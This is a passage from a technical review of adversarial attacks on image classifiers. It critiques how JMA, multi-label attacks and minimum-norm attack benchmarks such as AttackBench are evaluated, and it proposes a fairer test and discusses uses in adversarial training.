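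For example, SemA-ML scored 0.74 when it had to change 5 of 20 labels, though it never succeeded, and 0.50 when it had to change 10. An untouched image would score 0.75 and 0.50, since 15 and 10 of its labels already match the target.

The score is most informative in the 20-label test, where an untouched image scores zero. JMA scored 0.68, so it changed between 13 and 14 of the 20 labels on average. ML-C&W scored below 0.09, so it changed fewer than two on average.

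On data sets with more labels, the score makes failures look respectable. MS-COCO has 80 labels, so an untouched image scores about 0.875 when the attacker wants ten changes. Tondi and colleagues say that MLA-LP and SemA-ML work better there than on VOC2012 because their scores are higher, at 0.89 and 0.85. In fact, MLA-LP brought about one extra label into line and SemA-ML left the output slightly further from the target than it began. (The baseline is approximate, because the classifier makes some mistakes of its own.)

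### Newer networks and larger label sets

JMA appears to far outperform ML-C&W on other networks. Tondi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network (ResNet50), two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B), and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. The table shows JMA's lowest-distortion setting that reached 100 per cent success and ML-C&W's setting with the highest success rate. Mean square errors are again in millionths.

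| Data and network | Labels to change | JMA success (error) | ML-C&W success (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2012, ResNet50 | About 2 | 100% (3.3) | 58% (31) |
| VOC2012, ViT-B/16 | About 2 | 100% (39) | 81% (33) |
| VOC2012, CLIP | About 2 | 100% (1.6) | 14% (48) |
| VOC2012, ResNet50 | 10 | 100% (240) | 59% (110,000) |
| VOC2012, ViT-B/16 | 10 | 100% (160) | 74% (56,000) |
| VOC2012, CLIP | 10 | 100% (3.8) | see below |
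| MS-COCO, Swin-B | 10 | 100% (7.7) | 0% |
| MS-COCO, CLIP | 10 | 100% (19) | 21% (530) |
| NUS-WIDE, CLIP | 10 | 100% (7.8) | 0% |

JMA's results are impressive regardless of how well the competing attacks ran. It changed ten chosen labels on every image, often with very little distortion, and took less than two minutes per image even on the larger label sets.

The ML-C&W results are much harder to believe. An error of 0.11 on ResNet50 means that a typical pixel value changed by about 85 grey levels, which ruins the picture. Yet ML-C&W is supposed to penalise large perturbations, and its error on InceptionV3 stayed near 3 × 10⁻⁵ at every setting for the same task. On ResNet50, raising the starting constant from 0.01 to 0.5 and doubling the steps multiplied the error by 220. On MS-COCO with Swin-B, ML-C&W left 16 to 19 labels wrong, compared with about ten for the unmodified image. An attack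 that consistently ends further from its goal than it started probably has the wrong settings or a fault in its code.

The error of LOTS jumps in a similar way. In the two-label test, it was 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ on InceptionV3 but between 0.013 and 0.02 on the three newer networks, at least 1,600 times as large. Tondi and colleagues call LOTS more effective on the newer networks because its success rate rose, but it changed typical pixel values there by about 30 grey levels or more.

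The revised preprint also contains what must be a copying error. For ten label changes on VOC2012, it lists four ML-C&W settings each for ViT-B/16 and the CLIP classifier. In all four rows, the two networks have identical success rates, label scores, distortions, image-similarity scores and iteration counts, and only the times differ. One of the networks therefore has no usable ML-C&W result for this test. The numbers more likely belong to ViT-B/16, since ML-C&W succeeded on 81 per cent of images with that network in the two-label test and on only 14 per cent with CLIP.

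### Targets with consistent labels

Random changes to NUS-WIDE's labels often produce inconsistent combinations. SemA-ML avoids these combinations, so Tondi and colleagues also compared it with JMA on consistent targets.

In one test, the targets came from real images and required 4.4 label changes on average. JMA succeeded every time and SemA-ML 20 per cent of the time. In the other test, the goal was to switch off every label, which took 2.9 changes on average. JMA again succeeded every time, while SemA-ML succeeded 48 per cent of the time and had almost 90 times JMA's error. SemA-ML took 4.2 seconds, compared with 8.8 for JMA at its lowest-distortion setting. With ε = 0.5, JMA took 2.9 seconds and still had about a ninth of SemA-ML's error.

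This is a fairer test than random label changes, and JMA clearly outperforms SemA-ML on it. However, it doesn't test everything SemA-ML offers, because the experimenters gave both attacks a complete and consistent target, so JMA did not have to determine which related labels should change together.

### Projected gradient descent and newer multi-label attacks

Projected gradient descent needs very little adaptation for multi-label classifiers. In the version Liu and colleagues tested, the attacker only needs a loss that compares the network's scores with the target labels. Their paper appeared a year before the journal version of JMA.

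One study tried to switch on as many labels as possible, using nine attacks on two classifiers and four data sets, including VOC2012, NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO. Iterative attacks did much better than one-step attacks, and a few could switch on every label in a data set for some combinations of network and data. The smallest of these data sets has 20 labels, and most images contain only a few of the objects, so switching on every label changes nearly all of the output. JMA's rivals in the VOC2012 tests were therefore not the strongest available for large label changes. But a target with every label on may be easier to reach than a random mixture, and success within a fixed limit on perturbation size doesn't show how small the perturbations could have been.

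More recent work has moved towards attackers with less access. *MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted labels, without scores or gradients, and wants to hide one label while leaving the rest unchanged. The attack starts by finding the object with a separately trained detector and blurring it, which usually takes a large perturbation. It then discards changes to pixels that don't matter, divides the remaining pixels into groups, and improves one group at a time with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random variations and keeps those that work better.

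Chen and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often and with smaller perturbations than two earlier label-only attacks on VOC2007 and VOC2012. Like JMA, it looks for the smallest perturbation that gives an exact combination of labels, but it has no access to the Jacobian and must query the classifier to find which changes take little effort. Their review of attacks with full access covers the multi-label versions of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, MLA-LP and several adapted gradient methods, but not JMA.

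## Testing whether a perturbation is close to the smallest possible

Tondi and colleagues describe JMA's adversarial examples as "nearly optimal" in their paper's title. They prove that, for the linearised network, the dual gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the target region if the Jacobian has full rank and pixel limits are ignored. Measurements are needed to determine whether the final image is also close to the nearest one that fools the real network.

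Comparing attacks can show that a perturbation is far from the smallest possible, but it can't show that the perturbation is close to it, because every attack may have missed the same smaller perturbation.

On the one-hot traffic-sign classifier, JMA succeeded more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack at every JMA step size except the smallest. At the smallest, JMA's success rate almost equalled the Carlini–Wagner attack's best, but its perturbations were clearly longer, so they were probably not near the minimum. On code-word and multi-label classifiers, JMA usually did better than the other attacks tested, but there were few of these and some seem to have run badly. Tondi and colleagues did not test any of the minimum-norm attacks that lead current benchmarks, although the main ones date from 2019 to 2021.

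### The attack frontier and the optimality index

Nobody knows the true minimum for a large network. In its place, Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench uses the smallest successful perturbation found for each image after running many attacks on the same images. Scionis and colleagues call this collection of best results the attack frontier.

Let ρ(ε) be the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when an attack may use perturbations up to length ε. Let ε₀ be the length at which the frontier's curve reaches zero, and let S be the area under a curve between 0 and ε₀. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The optimality index of an attack is

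(ρ(0)ε₀ − S for the attack) / (ρ(0)ε₀ − S for the frontier).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images. The index is 1 if the attack matches the frontier on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. (The formula in the AttackBench paper has ρ(ε₀) where it should have ρ(0), but the text around it makes the meaning clear.)

Suppose that a network classifies four images correctly and that two attacks, A and B, find perturbations of these lengths:

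| Image | A | B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.8. The area under a curve is the average length, with anything above 0.8 counted as 0.8. The areas are 0.5 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.475 for the frontier. A's index is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.475), or 92 per cent, and B's is 77 per cent.

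A single very robust image can make these scores almost meaningless. If both attacks need a perturbation of length 8 for a fifth image, ε₀ becomes 8 and both A and B score 99 per cent, although A's perturbations for the first four images are still 16 per cent longer on average than the frontier's. This may be one reason why high scores are so common. In the Euclidean tests of Scionis and colleagues, every published score is above 93 per cent. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack scored 93.7 per cent and the best ensemble 98.4. At the standard perturbation size, the network's accuracy was 20.3 per cent against AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent against the ensemble, a bigger difference than one would expect from the two scores.

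The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. A new attack that finds shorter perturbations lowers the frontier and therefore the other attacks' scores. If all the attacks in the pool fail on an image for the same reason, the frontier is too high, and so are all the attacks' scores.

Low scores in the AttackBench tables need care. One software library's version of auto-PGD (a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size) made a single forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it cannot have searched for a perturbation. Its index should be zero, but it is 66 per cent in the table for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The error probably comes from how the software counts failures, so scores are more reliable for attacks that succeed on nearly every image.

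### The attacks to beat

No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues look for the best combination. They start with an empty ensemble and repeatedly give more computation to whichever attack raises the average index most per extra pass through the network. They built their ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network.

In the Euclidean norm, an ensemble limited to 4,000 forward and backward passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 held-out networks. The comparison of curves slightly favours the ensemble. AutoAttack tests only one perturbation size at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve dips below those lines, AutoAttack's score is too low. But the ensemble also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks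 at the standard size, which required no such estimate.

The Euclidean ensemble contains three attacks:

- ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, treats the wrong label as a constraint and adjusts the penalty for violating it during a single run, which avoids the Carlini–Wagner attack's search over c.
- PDGD, or primal-dual gradient descent, alternates between improving the perturbation and updating the weight on the misclassification condition.
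- APGD-min adapts auto-PGD to look for small perturbations. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient, then shrinks the allowed size after a success and expands it after a failure.

PDGD gets about half the computation in the largest ensemble, which uses 12,000 passes.

The selection procedure left two other strong attacks, DDN and FMN, out of the Euclidean ensembles. DDN (decoupling direction and norm) takes its direction from the gradient and sets the perturbation's length separately, reducing it after each success. It had ranked first in AttackBench's Euclidean tests. FMN (fast minimum-norm) also adjusts the allowed size as it runs, and it works with several measures of size. The procedure selects attacks for what they add to those already chosen, so a strong attack can be left out if the others find much the same perturbations.

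All five attacks reduce the network's output to a single number and follow its gradient. ALMA and PDGD are structurally most similar to JMA because each adjusts a weight on the misclassification condition, much like one of JMA's weights λ. But JMA has a separate weight for every rival class or label and solves for all of them before perturbing the image.

Cinà and colleagues also found that almost all of the best attacks separate the length of a step from the size of the gradient, and that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. JMA separates step length from gradient size, but after a failed full step it always moves the same distance ε.

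### How JMA's relatives perform

Neither JMA nor the backward-error attack is among the attacks listed in the AttackBench paper or in the pool of Scionis and colleagues. The most similar attacks in AttackBench are DeepFool and FAB, which also linearise the network and move towards a predicted boundary. The table gives their Euclidean index on five CIFAR-10 networks, for versions that succeeded on at least 92 per cent of images.

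| Network | DeepFool | FAB | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67% | 97% | 99% |
| Certified defence | 58% | 86% | 89% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27% | 97% | 98% |
| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 50% | 96% | 98% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 1% | 1% | 96% |

FAB is within three points of the best attack on the first four networks, so an attack that linearises the network can still find small perturbations. DeepFool is far behind. It measures each step from the current image and stops soon after the label changes, whereas FAB keeps pulling the result back towards the original. DeepFool also uses much less computation, which accounts for some of the gap. JMA measures its steps as DeepFool does, but adds a binary search at the end. The iterative backward-error attack controls the total perturbation, as FAB does. These scores suggest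 that JMA would benefit from the same control.

The defence in the last row is a problem for any attack that relies on the Jacobian. It keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can alter which units are active and make the Jacobian useless a short distance from where it was computed. DeepFool and FAB still changed almost every label, but with enormous perturbations. JMA's perturbations would probably be enormous too.

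AttackBench runs only untargeted attacks, so entering JMA in it would not test JMA's main idea. In a linearised network, the shortest untargeted perturbation only has to reach the nearest decision boundary, and DeepFool's formula already finds it. JMA's list of inequalities matters only when the attacker chooses the target output.

The limit of 2,000 passes per image would also be a problem, because JMA could compute up to 181 Jacobians for a ten-class classifier but only one for a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier. An attacker would have to use a shortcut, such as starting with the strongest rival classes.

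### A fair test

A test of whether JMA comes close to the minimum should include the kinds of output for which it was designed. It could proceed as follows:

1. Give every attack the same images and the same targets. Use at least 1,000 images, which would roughly halve the margin of error of the JMA tests. Include easy targets as well as random ones.
2. Count forward and backward passes together, including those in binary searches, restarts and failed runs. Save the shortest successful perturbation at regular intervals, so that readers can compare the attacks at any amount of computation.
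3. Adapt DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDGD to the classifier. They need a number that is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. For a multi-label classifier this can be the smallest value of cₜⱼzⱼ over all the labels, and for code words it can be the target string's smallest lead over any rival. A sum of the violations may give a smoother search, so try both.
4. Tune every attack on separate images, and check that its success rate approaches 100 per cent when it has plenty of computation and no limit on perturbation size.
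5. Include adversarially trained networks and at least one defence that obscures gradients. All the classifiers in the JMA tests had ordinary training, apart from the code-word design itself.
6. Round each image to 8 bits before checking its label, for every attack or for none.
7. Plot the share of images that have not yet reached the target at each perturbation size, with failures included. Compute the frontier with and without JMA, to show how often JMA finds something the other attacks miss.

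The results in AttackBench show how much the fourth step matters. On ImageNet, one version of auto-PGD had a Euclidean index of 96 per cent and another had 36 per cent. The main difference Cinà and colleagues found between the two was the default loss function. Rounding seems to matter as well. AttackBench lists two versions of DDN from the same library, one marked "NQ", presumably for "not quantised". On one adversarially trained network, the NQ version scored 98 per cent and the other scored 82 per cent.

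An attacker can also check a final perturbation Δ without comparing it with another attack's result. The attacker computes the Jacobian at the adversarial image and uses the dual to find the smallest total perturbation that the new linear approximation allows, with b + AJΔ on the right-hand side as before. The answer should be Δ itself if Δ is a local minimum, the boundaries are smooth and no pixel is at its limit. In the earlier example of sideways drift, the check would return (1, 0) for a perturbation of (1, 0.5), so about 11 per cent of the perturbation's length is unnecessary.

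This check requires computing only one more Jacobian. A perturbation can pass even if a shorter one exists elsewhere, such as across a different boundary, but failing by a wide margin is good evidence that the attack stopped too early. A similar test is to start DDN from JMA's result and measure how much DDN shortens the perturbation.

### Uses in training

Tondi and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three further uses for JMA. Because it is fast, it could shorten adversarial training, which needs a new set of attacks for every update of the network. It could also be used for adversarial training of multi-label classifiers, which is rare, and to strengthen randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input to prove that no small perturbation changes the answer.

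For ordinary classifiers, the saving is doubtful. Computing one Jacobian for ten classes takes as many backward passes as ten steps of projected gradient descent, and some established training methods use only one step. JMA's fastest CIFAR-10 runs took 1.2 seconds per image. At that speed, attacking all 50,000 training images once would take almost 17 hours, although processing them in batches would shorten this.

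Multi-label training is a more promising use, because JMA reaches exact label combinations that other attacks often miss. But a classifier with 80 labels needs 80 backward passes for each Jacobian, and the trainer has to choose among many possible targets. Adversarial training also normally uses the most damaging image within a fixed distance, whereas JMA's examples lie barely inside the target region, so they might need a margin to be useful for training.

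An older approach uses the Jacobian directly, with no attack. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, continue training a finished network with an added penalty on ‖J‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the logits' Jacobian. They justify the penalty with a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label, to first order:

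smallest perturbation ≥ (smallest logit gap) / (√2 ‖J‖).

The distance to a boundary is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between two rows of J. That length is at most √2 ‖J‖, so the distance is at least the logit gap divided by √2 ‖J‖. This bound relies on the linear approximation, so it doesn't prove that the real network is safe.

The bound can also be very loose. In the earlier network, where raising p lifts both logits by 10 and raising q moves them apart, ‖J‖ is 14.2. If the logits are 1 apart, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5, but the bound guarantees only that the length is at least 0.05. Almost all of ‖J‖ comes from p, which can't change the label. p would not affect a penalty on the differences between rows, but with K classes that penalty involves K(K − 1)/2 differences instead of K rows. Jakubovitz and Giryes report that their simpler penalty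 worked better and took less computation.

On an MNIST network, the penalty reduced the average ‖J‖ from 0.14 to 0.03. Halving every logit would also halve ‖J‖ without moving any decision boundary, so this reduction doesn't show that the network became four times as robust. Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured robustness and found that their method outperformed one-step adversarial training against DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. Both attacks are weak by current standards, so we can infer little from this result about how the method would perform against ALMA or PDGD.

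*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids computing derivatives with respect to the image by using values that a ReLU network already computes. At each layer, the method takes the difference between the values before and after the ReLU and sends it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives a direction in logit space. During training, it adds a multiple of this direction to the logits and penalises the network if the prediction changes. Sending the same difference backwards through the transposed weights gives a matching direction in image space.

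These image directions are related to adversarial perturbations. On an MNIST network, AutoAttack perturbations a tenth as long as the image vector changed the label of 28 per cent of images. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay along their few directions, the success rate fell to 9 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions only reduced it to 25 per cent. Attacks along the directions themselves succeeded only 8 per cent of the time, even with perturbations up to three times as long as AutoAttack's.

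The training method takes about as much computation as 2.8 steps of projected gradient descent. It matched 3-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2 per cent of the image's length, and 40-step training up to 1.2 per cent. Adversarial training was better against larger perturbations. Perturbations this small pose little threat even to an undefended network, which still classified 88 per cent of images correctly when AutoAttack could use perturbations of 7.5 per cent. Johnson and Rim tested only on MNIST and do not claim that the results carry over to larger images.

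Their shortcut can't replace the Jacobian in JMA because it reproduces the network's output at the current image, but not how that output responds to a small change. A real ReLU blocks small changes to every inactive unit, while the substitute removes only one direction per layer. The directions also don't depend on a target. They show only where the network is sensitive, as does the long axis of the ellipse in the effort calculation.
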